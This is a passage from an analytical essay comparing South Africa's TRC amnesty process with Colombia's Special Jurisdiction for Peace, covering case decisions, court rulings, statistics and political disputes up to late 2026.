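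Applicants had to admit an offence, or at least a wrong for which a victim could sue. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Report of the Amnesty Committee* acknowledges that this led to some perverse results. After the 1992 massacre at Boipatong, a court convicted a group of men, some of whom later said they had taken no part. Those who admitted guilt received amnesty and left prison, while those who may have been innocent stayed there because they had nothing to confess. The Committee could only recommend that the president look at their cases.

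The act also required the offence to have had a political objective. The Committee considered the motive, the context, the gravity of the offence, its target, whether an organisation had ordered or approved it, and how closely it related to the objective, including whether it was proportionate. The act excluded people who had acted out of personal malice or for personal gain, apart from paid informers.

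The Committee weighed these factors together instead of treating proportionality as a separate requirement, so no crime was in itself too grave for amnesty. The applicant's cause did not have to be just, and defending apartheid counted as a political objective just as fighting it did. The Committee had to judge how the crime related to the aim, and someone who thinks the aim itself was criminal may find this neutrality hard to accept.

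The law differed from de Klerk's by requiring full disclosure. An applicant had to describe his own part and that of everyone else involved, including anything they did afterwards to destroy evidence. If he lied about an important point, he would be refused amnesty. But the Committee held that the duty covered only the incident in the application, so a policeman could confess to one murder that investigators had nearly solved and keep quiet about others they would probably never uncover. The Committee accepted that this was a serious criticism but blamed the wording of the act.

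The Committee had to hold a hearing if an application looked political and concerned killing, abduction, torture or severe ill-treatment, which the act called gross violations of human rights. It notified victims and the people the applicant had implicated. Both groups could attend, testify, produce evidence and have a lawyer, and the Committee often let their lawyers cross-examine the applicant. Victims had no veto. The act obliged the Committee to grant amnesty if it was satisfied that the applicant met the tests. There was no formal burden of proof, and where nobody else had survived or come forward, the panel had only the applicant's version to judge.

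The Committee began with five members, including three judges, and grew to nineteen, all of them lawyers. President Mandela appointed them. A High Court judge had to preside over each hearing, and panels gave written reasons. Someone who disagreed with a decision could not appeal it, but could ask the High Court to check whether it was justifiable on the facts. By the time the Committee reported, people had brought eight such cases, and the court had sent two back.

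Amnesty ended criminal and civil liability for the act. A prisoner serving a sentence for it went free, and officials removed the conviction from his record. His employer, even if it was the state, was no longer liable either, though any damages a court had already awarded against him still stood. A refused applicant could face trial, but prosecutors could not use what he had disclosed or any evidence they had found through it. This protection encouraged people to apply, but it also made refused applicants harder to convict.

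### One grant and one refusal

Jeffrey Benzien, a Cape Town policeman, tortured ANC prisoners in the 1980s by holding a wet bag over their heads until they began to suffocate. In July 1987 he shot dead Ashley Kriel, a 20-year-old member of the ANC's armed wing. At his amnesty hearing in 1997, several of the people he had tortured questioned him in person. Tony Yengeni, by then a member of Parliament, asked him to demonstrate the method, and Benzien did so on a volunteer. Benzien also reminded Yengeni how quickly he had given up a comrade under torture.

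Benzien passed the political tests easily, since he was a policeman acting against members of a liberation movement and had tortured them to find weapons and other fighters. Whether he had met the disclosure requirement was more doubtful. He said he could not remember much of what his victims described, and he claimed that the gun had gone off in a struggle with Kriel, whose family believed Benzien had executed him. The Committee accepted his account and granted him amnesty in 1999. His victims obtained a public admission of torture that no trial had produced, but he went free on an account of the killing that Kriel's family thought was false.

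Janusz Walus, a Polish immigrant, shot Chris Hani, the leader of the South African Communist Party, in the driveway of his home on 10 April 1993. Clive Derby-Lewis, a former member of Parliament for the right-wing Conservative Party, helped plan the murder. A court sentenced both men to death, but the Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty before the state could execute them. They applied for amnesty in April 1996. The Communist Party and Hani's family opposed their applications.

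Derby-Lewis argued that his party's leader had announced a "third freedom struggle" in 1990, which he understood as a call to arms. The murder was plainly political, and killing the man many saw as Mandela's successor was a direct way to wreck the negotiations. But the Committee found that the party had never adopted assassination as a policy or authorised this one, so the two men had not acted on its behalf. It also found that they had not told the whole truth, particularly about a list of names and addresses the police had found at Walus's flat. It refused both applications in April 1999, and the High Court upheld the refusal in December 2000.

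The requirement to act for an organisation had uncomfortable results. In 1993 a group of young men in Gugulethu, a township near Cape Town, killed Amy Biehl, a white American student who had driven friends home. They belonged to a student body aligned with the Pan Africanist Congress, whose armed wing used the slogan "one settler, one bullet" and regarded all white people as settlers. The Committee granted her killers amnesty in 1998, and her parents did not oppose it. The law could therefore treat killing a stranger for the colour of her skin as political when a movement encouraged it, yet deny amnesty for the planned murder of a party leader when no party had backed it.

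### How many people received amnesty

The Amnesty Committee's report gives the number of applications as 7,115, but an earlier volume of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report* gives 7,127. The applications concerned more than 14,000 incidents. Peace Accords Matrix collected the running totals announced by the TRC and the press.

| Date | Granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| August 1998 | 151 | 4,292 |
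| December 1999 | 568 | 5,287 |
| March 2001 | 913 | 5,457 |

The United States Institute of Peace's *Truth Commission* gives 849 grants and 5,392 refusals. Both figures fall between those in the last two rows, so they probably come from an unfinished count. The Committee continued until the end of May 2001, so the final number of grants is likely to be higher than 913.

By March 2001 the Committee had granted about one in seven of the applications it had decided, a low rate that partly reflects who applied. About 65 per cent of the applications came from people in custody, many of them ordinary criminals trying to present crimes such as robbery as political. The Committee decided 5,489 applications without a hearing, and it could refuse a case in this way when it found no political objective. Between December 1999 and March 2001, when it was mostly dealing with the harder cases, it granted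 345 applications and refused 170, about two grants for each refusal.

Applicants with a real political record did better still in at least one group. Thirty members of the Northern Transvaal Security Branch, a police unit that pursued political opponents, applied for amnesty for crimes that included 45 murders. According to the Apartheid Museum's *Unfinished business*, the Committee granted amnesty in 120 instances and refused it in nine. The overall totals therefore mainly show that the Committee kept out people whose crimes had nothing to do with politics, not that full disclosure was a demanding test.

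### The AZAPO judgment

The Azanian People's Organisation (AZAPO), a black consciousness group that had boycotted the 1994 election, challenged the act before the Amnesty Committee had held many hearings. Relatives of Steve Biko, the activist who died after police beat him in 1977, and of other murdered opponents of apartheid joined the challenge. According to the University of Michigan Law School's summary, *Azanian Peoples Organisation (AZAPO) and others v. President of the Republic* (1996), the applicants asked the Constitutional Court to strike down section 20(7), which ended criminal and civil liability. They argued that it took away their constitutional right to have a court decide their disputes.

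Ismail Mahomed, the court's deputy president, wrote the main judgment, which upheld the section on 25 July 1996. He accepted that amnesty interfered with the right, but reasoned that the Constitution's closing text required amnesty and that a constitution may limit the rights it grants. He suggested that the drafters might have wanted this because most of the crimes had happened in secret and the evidence had disappeared, so victims would often get neither a conviction nor the truth unless the perpetrators had a reason to talk. Perpetrators who could still be sued would also keep silent.

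Mahomed also relied on the bargaining argument, writing that without amnesty "the historic bridge itself might never have been erected". According to a passage in the judgment, soldiers and policemen who have been agents of terror do not change overnight and still have their weapons. Daily Maverick's *Dangers of digging for truth* (2026) reports that a prosecutor quoted this passage in testimony thirty years later.

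The state's immunity was harder to defend, because the state had no secrets to offer in return. Mahomed reasoned that Parliament could spend limited money on reparations for many victims, and on needs such as housing and schools, instead of paying large damages to the few who could still prove a claim. This argument depended on the state providing reparations. The TRC recommended paying victims between 17,000 and 22,000 rand a year for six years, but in 2003 the government decided on a single payment of 30,000 rand.

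The court's treatment of international law drew the sharpest criticism. Mahomed thought the Geneva Conventions' duty to prosecute applied to wars between states, and noted that Article 6(5) of Additional Protocol II encourages amnesty after civil wars. John Dugard, a South African international lawyer, objected that the judges had hardly considered whether customary law required the prosecution of crimes against humanity. The interim Constitution required judges to have regard to international law when interpreting rights, and the UN General Assembly had long described apartheid as a crime against humanity.

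Ziyad Motala, another law professor, made a related complaint about the judges' method. Both objections have merit, but accepting them would not necessarily have decided the case, because the closing text of the Constitution would still have required some amnesty. The judges would have had to decide whether that amnesty could cover the worst crimes.

### Who granted amnesty to whom?

The negotiators of 1993 promised amnesty, the Parliament elected in 1994 set its terms, and the Amnesty Committee decided who received it. Mandela sometimes spoke as if the decision were his. In November 1995 he said of de Klerk, "I will decide who gets indemnity, not he" (Los Angeles Times, 1995). The act he had signed four months earlier let him appoint the Committee's members but not grant amnesty himself.

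The amnesty was clearly not a self-amnesty for the state's agents, because their former enemies held a majority in Parliament and the voters included the people they had oppressed. The case is less clear for the ANC's own members, since their party dominated Parliament and wrote a law under which its bombers and killers could go free. The TRC held the ANC responsible for gross violations, including bombs in restaurants and bars, landmines, and the torture and killing of its own members in exile. To the family of a civilian killed by an ANC bomb, the law could look like a self-amnesty.

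The best test of the process's independence is how the Committee treated the ANC's leaders. Thirty-seven senior members of the party applied collectively, accepting political responsibility for what their followers had done, and the Committee granted them amnesty without requiring any of them to describe a specific crime. The National Party and the TRC itself challenged the decision in the Cape High Court, which set it aside in May 1998. A new panel refused the applications the following year because the leaders had not identified any offences for which it could grant amnesty.

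The 3,500 policemen and the 37 ANC leaders each asked for protection in general terms, and officials willing to help them at first let the applications through. Both applications failed because the law required applicants to name an offence, but only after a change of government in the policemen's case and a lawsuit in the ANC leaders' case. In the ANC case the law constrained the people in power, which no condition had done in Peru or Chile.

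The governing party also failed to control what the TRC published. Hours before the commission handed over its report in October 1998, the ANC asked a court to block the findings against it, and the judge dismissed the application with costs. De Klerk had more success. The commission blacked out its finding on what he knew about a police bombing because it feared his lawsuit would delay the whole report.

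Victims could vote for Parliament, testify and oppose an application, which is far more than Peruvian or Chilean victims could do, but none of this shows that they consented. Biko's relatives had not taken part in the negotiations and opposed the law in court in the AZAPO case, yet they still lost the right to sue anyone who obtained amnesty. The policemen involved in his death applied for amnesty, but the Committee refused them in 1999 because they still claimed that his injuries were an accident. In 2003 prosecutors decided not to charge them.

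### Did South Africans think it was fair?

In *Truth, Justice, and Reconciliation* (2002), the American political scientist James Gibson reported an experiment on how fair South Africans considered amnesty to be. It was part of a national survey of more than 3,700 people, conducted in 2000 and 2001. Respondents heard a short story about a man who received amnesty for political violence, then judged how fair this was to the victims. The researchers randomly varied whether the victims' families could tell their story at the hearing, received compensation, or heard an apology, and whether the man faced social consequences for what he had done.

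Each person heard a randomly assigned version, so differences in the answers can be attributed to the details and not to the respondents' politics. People judged the amnesty fairer when the families received compensation or had a chance to speak, and when the man apologised. Gibson concluded that most people find amnesty unfair, but that other kinds of justice can partly make up for this.

In the experiment, the public cared about some things that the 1995 act did not guarantee. The law gave victims a hearing, but it did not require an apology, and compensation came late and was smaller than the TRC had recommended. The experiment was limited because respondents judged an invented case, and most of them had not lost a relative to a killer who went free. Gibson also did not vary who granted the amnesty, so his results cannot show whether people would have objected more to the same terms from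 de Klerk.

### The prosecutions that did not follow

The exchange made sense only if those who refused it faced a real risk of trial, as they did early on. In 1996 a court sent Eugene de Kock, who had commanded a police death squad, to prison for life, and many other policemen applied for amnesty soon afterwards. The army's commanders had less to fear. In October 1996 a judge acquitted Malan and other officers tried over the murder of 13 people in KwaZulu-Natal, and relatively few soldiers applied. For the general in the invented example, the acquittal lowered the risk of prison so far that confessing seemed a bad choice.

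After the TRC finished, the threat of prosecution almost disappeared. Silas Ramaite, a former senior prosecutor, testified in February 2026 that the justice minister, Brigitte Mabandla, had told him in 2004 to halt all TRC cases and wait for a mandate from an Amnesty Task Team of officials from the prosecuting authority, the justice department, the intelligence agency, the police and the army. He also said that the police commissioner, Jackie Selebi, had some 400 case files "dumped" on another investigating unit while detectives were still working on them, according to Thamm (2026), in *Former justice minister Brigitte Mabandla halted TRC cases*. Ramaite said that in hindsight he should have acted differently.

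The government then adopted a prosecution policy that let prosecutors drop cases against people who made a full disclosure. Critics called it a "back-door amnesty" because it used criteria much like the TRC's without the public hearings, and the High Court struck it down in 2008. In 2007 Vlok and the former police commissioner, Johan van der Merwe, pleaded guilty to trying to murder Frank Chikane, a church leader whose clothes security agents had poisoned. They received suspended sentences. Chikane welcomed the outcome because the men had put their deeds on record in court. Yasmin Sooka, a former TRC commissioner, objected that they had concealed the full truth and protected their superiors.

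Witnesses have suggested why the ANC would protect apartheid's policemen, even though its members had been the main victims. The Committee had refused the party's leaders collective amnesty, so prosecutors could in theory charge them too. People around a lawyer for the former generals had told Selebi that prosecutors were about to arrest 37 prominent ANC figures, including him and President Thabo Mbeki. If this explains the delay, the two sides ended up with a reciprocal amnesty that Parliament had never passed and that required no confession.

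The evidence for a deal is contested. Vusi Pikoli, the chief prosecutor whom Mbeki suspended in 2007, has testified to political interference. Mbeki and his successor Jacob Zuma deny it. Sowetan's *WATCH LIVE* (2026) reports that Mokotedi Mpshe, who later headed the prosecuting authority for a time, denied receiving direct political instructions but described bitter conflict within the authority. Imtiaz Cajee, whose uncle Ahmed Timol died after police threw him from a tenth-floor window in 1971, used to blame politicians. Daily Maverick's *Restless ghosts* (2026) reports that he withdrew that claim in his testimony and instead accused three prosecutors of "deliberate ineptitude". Political interference and deliberate ineptitude by prosecutors would both leave the killers unpunished, but only political interference would mean that the government had in effect granted them amnesty.

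Delay has protected some suspects much as an amnesty would have. João Rodrigues, the last policeman to see Timol alive, fought his prosecution through the courts and died in 2021 without a verdict. About 130 cases were still open in April 2026. The head of the prosecutors' TRC unit testified that suspects had formed a WhatsApp group to warn each other when investigators were coming, and that one had set his dogs on the investigators.

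In January 2025 the families of 25 victims went to court to demand damages and an inquiry, and President Cyril Ramaphosa set up a judicial commission that year. Its chair is Sisi Khampepe, a retired Constitutional Court judge who had served on the Amnesty Committee and on the panel that refused amnesty to Hani's killers. Mbeki and Zuma tried to have her removed. The Constitutional Court dismissed their application on 31 August 2026, as Thamm (2026) reports in *Ex-presidents fail in bid to remove Sisi Khampepe*.

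Jeff Radebe, who became justice minister after Mabandla, said he knew nothing of any deal (Thamm, 2026, *Saw nothing, heard nothing, former justice minister Jeff Radebe tells inquiry*). In October Mabandla denied instructing Ramaite to stop (Thamm, *Former justice minister Brigitte Mabandla denies instruction to halt post-TRC prosecutions*). Unless documents settle the point, the commission has to choose between two people's memories of a conversation in 2004. As of late October, its report was due on 18 December 2026 (Diarra, 2026, *Khampepe Commission Tests South Africa's Rule of Law*).

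## Colombia's Special Jurisdiction for Peace

Law 1820, which Colombia's Congress passed in December 2016, gives amnesty for rebellion and connected offences. Grave crimes go to the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (SJP), the court system that the 2016 peace accord created. There, a full confession by the people most responsible for those crimes leads to a conviction and a lighter sanction. People often describe the accord as a later version of South Africa's exchange, but in that exchange the perpetrators of the worst crimes could go free if they told the truth.

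The usual description fits lower-ranking offenders better. The SJP can drop cases against people who were not among the most responsible, if they meet its conditions. Nearly all who have benefited are soldiers and police.

### What Law 1820 forgives

A guerrilla needs amnesty for more than rebellion, because he will usually have carried illegal weapons, used forged papers and shot at soldiers. Law 1820 covers such offences if he committed them to further the rebellion. It even covers killing a soldier in combat, if the killing complied with the laws of war. This is close to the ICRC's reading of Article 6(5).

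Drug trafficking was harder to classify, since the FARC guerrillas paid for much of their war with cocaine. The SJP decides case by case whether a fighter trafficked drugs to finance the rebellion, which the amnesty can cover, or to enrich himself, which it cannot.

The law excludes genocide, crimes against humanity, serious war crimes, hostage-taking, torture, extrajudicial execution, forced disappearance, sexual violence, forced displacement and recruitment of children from the amnesty, so the amnesty itself passes the scope test.

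President Juan Manuel Santos, whose government negotiated the accord, granted thousands of amnesties by decree in 2017, while the fighters were handing their weapons to the UN. The SJP has granted about 1,000 more to former fighters, its president, Danilo Rojas, said in an interview reported in Blu Radio's *Danilo Rojas aclara alcance de sanciones en la JEP* in late November 2026.

### How a case moves through the SJP

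The SJP began work in March 2018. A committee of five, rather than the government or the FARC, chose its judges. The UN secretary-general, Colombia's Supreme Court and three other institutions each named one member of the committee. The secretary-general named Diego García-Sayán, who had written the opinion on peace and punishment in the El Mozote case.

Three chambers sort the cases. The Amnesty Chamber decides which of the FARC's crimes qualify for amnesty under Law 1820. The Legal Situations Chamber deals mainly with soldiers and police who were not among the most responsible. The Acknowledgement Chamber handles the gravest crimes, which it has grouped into eleven "macro-cases", such as kidnapping by the FARC or the army's killing of civilians. It gathers reports from victims' organisations and state bodies, questions suspects, and charges the people it considers most responsible.

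The accused can then admit the charges, usually at a public hearing in front of their victims, and a separate tribunal sentences them. If they deny the charges, the SJP's own prosecutors take them to trial. The sanction depends on whether and when they admit their crimes.

| What the accused does | Sanction | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the crimes fully to the Acknowledgement Chamber | An "own" sanction: restorative work, with limits on where the person may live and travel, but no prison | 5 to 8 years |
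| Admits them late, before the tribunal gives judgment | An "alternative" sanction: prison | 5 to 8 years |
| Denies them and loses at trial | An "ordinary" sanction: prison | 15 to 20 years |

The minimum is two years for people in the first two rows whose part in the crimes was not decisive. Even the harshest of these sanctions is mild by Colombian standards. An ordinary court sentenced General Jesús Armando Arias Cabrales to 35 years for forced disappearances committed in 1985, when the army retook the Palace of Justice in Bogotá from guerrillas.

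South Africa left the people who failed to get amnesty to ordinary prosecutors, who seldom pursued them. In Colombia, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (SJP) both rewards confessions and tries the people who refuse to confess, so the threat of trial does not depend on a different institution prosecuting them later, though it does depend on the SJP surviving long enough to hold the trials.

People who benefit from the SJP must also keep meeting its conditions, whereas South Africans who received amnesty owed nothing further. They must appear when the SJP calls them, tell what they know, contribute to reparation and commit no new crimes. If the SJP suspects a breach, it investigates and can reduce the person's benefits or, for a serious breach, expel them and send their case to the ordinary courts.

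The SJP used this power to expel Iván Márquez, who had led the FARC's negotiating team, after he took up arms again in 2019. A FARC dissident known as Yako, implicated in the murder of the presidential candidate Miguel Uribe Turbay, has also lost the benefit the SJP gave him, according to a headline in Semana's *La JEP se cerraría en 2028* (2026).

### Waivers for soldiers and police

Colombia's constitution allows amnesty only for political crimes, such as rebellion, so amnesty does not cover crimes that soldiers commit while defending the government. Law 1820 therefore gives soldiers and police a separate benefit, a waiver of criminal prosecution, which ends their liability much as an amnesty would.

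The waiver in Law 1820 excludes the same grave crimes as the amnesty. But the constitutional rules for the transition also let the SJP concentrate on the people most responsible and conditionally give up prosecuting the rest. In 2023 its appeal judges ruled that people who played a lesser part in grave crimes can have their cases closed without a sanction if they contribute to truth and reparation. A private who helped to kill a farmer and dress the body as a guerrilla can confess and avoid a sentence, which is very close to the South African bargain.

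The SJP had granted 1,030 waivers by 10 September 2026, according to Confirmado's *La Jurisdicción Especial para la Paz de Colombia exonera de persecución penal* (2026). Later that month, Infobae's *Este sería el texto de la reforma constitucional* (2026) put the total at 1,070, with 95 per cent going to members of the security forces. By late November, Rojas counted 1,179 and compared them with the roughly 1,000 amnesties for former guerrillas to show that the SJP treats both sides alike.

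The comparison is weaker than he suggests. His figure for the guerrillas omits the thousands of amnesties that Santos granted by decree. The two benefits also cover different conduct, because a guerrilla's amnesty cannot cover a massacre, while a soldier's waiver may cover a minor part in one. The totals do not show how many of the waivers concern killings.

### From Havana to Congress

Colombia had made a very different bargain with its right-wing paramilitaries a decade earlier. The government of Álvaro Uribe negotiated their demobilisation between 2002 and 2006, but Bosdriesz (2019), in *Furthering the fight against impunity in Latin America*, objects to calling this a peace process, because the two sides had never been at war and had often worked together. A 2003 decree let the government pardon paramilitaries who were not suspected of atrocities, which covered most of the men because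 investigators had not looked into most of the crimes. One of Bosdriesz's interviewees thought that about 14,000 of them never saw a judge.

The commanders, some of whom already faced investigations or convictions, wanted a promise of "not one day in jail". Civil society groups resisted, and the government withdrew its first proposal. The Justice and Peace Law of 2005 gave commanders who confessed five to eight years in prison, the same range that the SJP later adopted for two of its three sanctions.

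Bosdriesz draws on two Colombian scholars, Rodrigo Uprimny and María Paula Saffon, who call victims' rights "virtuous restrictions" on peace talks. Negotiators who believe that a court will overturn a blanket amnesty have a reason to look for an alternative both sides can accept, even if they disagree with the rule. The paramilitary talks partly support this idea, though domestic pressure also mattered.

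The government and the FARC negotiated in Havana from late 2012. In the second half of 2014 the negotiators heard five delegations of twelve victims each, including victims of the FARC, the paramilitaries and the state. Some of them faced the men who had ordered the crimes against them. The victims had no veto, but they made it much harder for either side to pretend that the other had committed all the atrocities. The parties announced the outline of the SJP in September 2015.

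Santos signed the accord with Rodrigo Londoño, the FARC's commander, on 26 September 2016, and put it to a plebiscite on 2 October. Voters rejected it by 50.2 per cent to 49.8, a margin of about 54,000 votes out of nearly 13 million. Just over a third of the electorate voted. Uribe, by then a senator, led the "No" campaign, whose main complaint was that FARC leaders guilty of atrocities would avoid prison and could stand for election. Some of the places that had suffered most voted heavily for the accord. In Bojayá, where a FARC bomb killed dozens of people sheltering in a church in 2002, about 96 per cent of voters supported it.

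The government met the accord's opponents and took their objections back to Havana. The new text put a time limit on the SJP, removed foreign judges, required the FARC to declare its assets, and specified more precisely where people serving sanctions would have to live. The FARC refused to give up the two points that had angered voters most, so its leaders could still avoid prison and hold office.

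The parties signed the revised accord on 24 November, and Congress ratified it six days later without a second plebiscite. No member voted against it, because Uribe's party walked out. In December the Constitutional Court held that popular approval could be a process ending in a vote of Congress. The ruling helped the accord legally, and the accord's critics still resent it.

In later rulings the Constitutional Court approved the amendment that created the SJP and upheld most of Law 1820, but still required beneficiaries to provide truth and reparation to their victims. It also held that the SJP could not compel civilians to appear, so businessmen and politicians who had financed armed groups could choose whether to submit to it.

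### Who granted what to whom?

The amnesty for the guerrillas raises little concern about self-dealing. An elected government negotiated it with its enemies, Congress enacted it, and the guerrillas controlled neither the government nor Congress. The FARC asked for more than it got, and its leaders could still be convicted of their worst crimes.

The benefits for soldiers and police differ because the state gave them to its own agents. The government's team in Havana included a retired head of the armed forces and a retired head of the police. Santos had been defence minister from 2006 to 2009, when the army was killing large numbers of civilians and reporting them as guerrillas. The accord also kept former presidents outside the SJP's jurisdiction and left Congress to investigate them, as the constitution already provided.

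The amendment that set up the SJP defined when a military commander is responsible for crimes by subordinates. Fatou Bensouda, then the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), warned the Constitutional Court in 2017 that this definition was narrower than the ICC's. The FARC agreed to benefits for both sides, but its consent gives the army's victims little protection, because a guerrilla commander who wanted leniency for himself had little reason to object to leniency for generals.

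However, the government did not choose the judges or decide individual cases, and the army's worst crimes remained open to prosecution. The SJP has also pursued senior officers. In 2023 it charged General Mario Montoya, who commanded the army while Santos was defence minister, over killings of civilians in Antioquia. A government trying only to protect its own men would have been unwise to create such a court. The soldiers' benefits originated in the same way as a self-amnesty, but their conditions and the judges' independence make them much stricter than anything Fujimori or Pinochet gave his men.

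### The first sentences and what the appeal judges changed

The SJP's tribunal gave its first two sentences on 16 and 18 September 2025, more than seven years after the court opened. One was against seven members of the Secretariat, the FARC's last governing body, and the other was against twelve former soldiers of the La Popa Battalion. Victims, defendants and state bodies filed 31 appeals, according to El Espectador's *La JEP deja en firme sus dos primeras sentencias* (2026). The SJP's Appeals Section upheld the main convictions in both cases on 1 July 2026.

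The seven FARC leaders, Londoño among them, were responsible for more than 21,000 kidnappings. The guerrillas took hostages to raise money, force prisoner exchanges and control territory. The judges upheld convictions for hostage-taking and homicide as war crimes, and for murder, forced disappearance and severe deprivation of liberty as crimes against humanity. The judges also held five of the seven responsible as commanders for failing to prevent torture, sexual violence and forced displacement.

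All seven had acknowledged responsibility, so the sanction was eight years of restorative work. The appeal judges kept it but rewrote much of the detail. Bermúdez Liévano (2026) writes in *Colombia*, a report for Justice Info, that they aimed to clarify a "vague" first judgment. They revoked 36 of its orders, according to KienyKe, a Colombian news site. Some of the work was imprecisely defined, some overlapped with the men's existing duties under the continuing conditions, and some gave victims too small a part in deciding the sanction.

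The judges added 35 projects that victims had proposed. They also set working hours, places of residence, strict supervision and a seven-phase timetable running from 15 August 2026 to February 2034. The men must clear landmines, help to search for the disappeared, and build roads and other infrastructure. These details matter because an own sanction punishes only through restricted liberty and compulsory work, and without a specified residence and deadlines it is hard to distinguish from ordinary employment.

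Soldiers from La Popa, a battalion based in Valledupar near the Caribbean coast, killed civilians between 2002 and 2005 and presented them as guerrillas who had died in combat. Colombians call these killings "false positives". The case covers 135 victims in 77 incidents, including members of the Kankuamo, Wiwa and Wayúu indigenous peoples, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. The appeal judges upheld the men's convictions for murder and forced disappearance. They also upheld the work the men must do, which starts with a mausoleum of more than 700 ossuaries in Valledupar's cemetery.

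The judges revoked some convictions in both cases for procedural reasons. They removed slavery from the FARC judgment because the defendants had never had a chance to accept or reject that charge, but the same acts still counted as torture, cruel treatment and other crimes. They removed persecution and torture from the soldiers' judgment because the SJP had added those crimes without following the legal procedure. Victims may find this frustrating, since they had wanted these crimes named on the record. But a system that rewards people for admitting their crimes has to tell them exactly which crimes they are admitting. Otherwise a later defendant could reasonably fear that confessing to one crime would bring a conviction for another.

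### Is it impunity?

In Blu Radio's *Radicado proyecto de reforma constitucional para no prorrogar la JEP desde 2028*, Enrique Gómez, a senator from the right-wing party Salvación Nacional, accuses the SJP of seeking "to amnesty what cannot be amnestied". This is legally wrong, because the seven men he has in mind were convicted of war crimes and crimes against humanity. His complaint about "a simulation of penalties" is more serious, since none of the seven will go to prison if they comply, and two were senators when the tribunal sentenced them.

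Human Rights Watch made a similar argument in 2015, objecting that the planned sanctions were too light for people responsible for the worst crimes. García-Sayán's opinion in the El Mozote case would support the SJP's leniency towards people who admit their guilt. But he was writing about peace deals in general, and the Inter-American Court has not ruled directly on the SJP's sanctions.

Rojas replies that the SJP did not invent its sanctions. The parties negotiated them, and the Constitutional Court and the ICC prosecutor's office accepted them. This defends the judges, who have to apply the law, but it does not show that the law is just. His better reply is that the SJP's work has allowed the state to return 287 bodies to their families, whereas ordinary courts had no member of the Secretariat in custody for the kidnappings. Those courts had convicted several FARC leaders in their absence.

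This argument is stronger for the guerrillas than for the soldiers. The FARC's leaders were at large and still commanded an army, so the realistic alternative to the SJP's sanctions was probably more war. The soldiers were within the state's reach, and ordinary courts had already convicted hundreds of them for false positives. Some of the soldiers who now benefit from the SJP would otherwise have served long sentences. The SJP's advantage in these cases is the information it gets from the soldiers' confessions. Ordinary courts mostly convicted low-ranking soldiers and treated each killing separately, whereas the SJP has used confessions to trace how pressure from above for high body counts led to more than 7,000 killings. Catalina Díaz Gómez, the president of the Acknowledgement Chamber, gives that figure in El Espectador's *La Justicia Penal Militar fue un mecanismo de encubrimiento*.

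The victims' objections are more specific than the politicians'. In the FARC case, victims, their organisations and the inspector general's office raised 52 complaints against the first judgment, and the appeal judges accepted many of them. People who bring such appeals want a better sanction and do not necessarily reject the system. But the figures give little information about victims who never took part because they did not believe in the system.

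Compensation is another source of anger. President Abelardo de la Espriella has criticised the FARC for failing to hand over the assets it promised, and has pointed out that only two million of the ten million officially registered victims have received compensation, according to El Espectador's *De la Espriella lanzó críticas al Acuerdo por "insuficiente reparación material"*. The complaint is fair, but the government's Victims' Unit, not the SJP, pays compensation, and a state company manages the FARC's assets.

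### De la Espriella in office

De la Espriella, who took office in August 2026, had called the SJP a court of impunity and campaigned on abolishing it. An earlier president, Iván Duque, tried to change parts of its governing law in 2019, but Congress and the Constitutional Court stopped him. El Colombiano's *¿Cuáles son las propuestas en el Congreso para cambiar la JEP?* points out that abolition would require a constitutional amendment and would break commitments that the state made to the UN and to the countries that guaranteed the accord. De la Espriella has not abolished the court, but he has cut its budget and criticised it, and his allies in Congress have tried to close it early or weaken it.

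In September De la Espriella moved to transfer 100,000 million pesos from the SJP's budget to the ordinary courts, which are short of judges and investigators. Alejandro Ramelli, then the SJP's president, complained in a letter to the ICC prosecutor's office. De la Espriella objected to the letter and denied having "a policy of revenge against the SJP", according to Radio Santa Fe's *De la Espriella rechaza alcance y tono de queja* (2026). The cut then grew to 170,000 million pesos, and the government fixed it by decree.

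Rojas, who succeeded Ramelli, says the SJP will move from a building of 15,000 square metres to one of 4,200 and cancel 80 to 85 per cent of its service contracts. Many of these contracts paid for lawyers for the roughly 18,000 people under its jurisdiction and for psychological support for victims. Defendants need lawyers when deciding whether to confess to murder, so cutting the legal contracts could make the SJP's cases slower and less fair.

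In November the president said the SJP had "served for nothing" except creating bureaucracy and had cost 170 trillion pesos, according to Semana's *Abelardo De La Espriella arremete contra la JEP*. That is a thousand times the budget cut, so he may have confused trillions with billions.

Gómez introduced a constitutional amendment on 23 September to close the SJP in March 2028. Under the current rules, the SJP can bring charges until that date and then has another five years for trials. The time limit is one of the concessions the accord's opponents won after the plebiscite. The amendment would have cancelled the five extra years and sent unfinished cases to other courts. A Senate committee approved it on 28 October with eleven votes, but on 18 November opposition senators left the chamber to deny the full Senate a quorum. The amendment could no longer get the four debates it needed by 16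 December, according to Infobae's *Proyecto que buscaba acabar con la JEP se hundió en el Senado* (2026). Ariel Ávila, one of the senators who left, defended the tactic as a way to save the SJP and find out who had financed illegal armed groups. Gómez intends to try again in 2027.

Uribe's party, the Centro Democrático, has proposed another amendment. A military court would automatically review every SJP sentence against a soldier or policeman and could change it only in his favour, according to Infobae's *El Centro Democrático presentó proyecto para revisar los fallos de la JEP* (2026). The party argues that judges need to understand military operations and the laws of war. Semana's *JEP cuestiona ante el Congreso reforma que cambiaría reglas* reports that the SJP told Congress the amendment would have a lower court review a higher one, and that the Constitutional Court has kept grave human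 rights violations away from military judges since 1997. Díaz Gómez added that former soldiers had told the SJP how military judges once helped them cover up killings.

Military expertise would be a weak justification for a review that can only help the convicted man, and only if he served the state, because an expert judge could just as easily find that a sentence was too light. Peru made a similar change in 2026 when it moved many cases against soldiers to military courts.

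On 28 November De la Espriella told a convention of veterans that he would present a bill to find "just legal solutions" for soldiers and police on trial or in prison over acts related to their service. He named the bill after Arias Cabrales, the general convicted over the Palace of Justice, and called him a hero. Infobae's *De La Espriella presentará iniciativa para ayudar a uniformados procesados* (2026) reports that the SJP excluded Arias Cabrales from its jurisdiction in March 2023. The Supreme Court refused to reopen his conviction in 2024.

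At the start of December the bill known as the "Ley Arias Cabrales" had no official text, so it was unclear whom it would help or what would happen to existing convictions, according to Caracol Radio's *Gobierno anunció ‘Ley Arias Cabrales’ enfocada en dar alivio jurídico* (2026). The president said it would take account of age, illness and how long a case had lasted, the same reasons that Peru's government gave for its 2025 amnesty. If the bill frees men convicted of forced disappearance without any of the conditions the SJP imposes, it will be an amnesty from the state to its own agents.

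### Promises that people have already relied on

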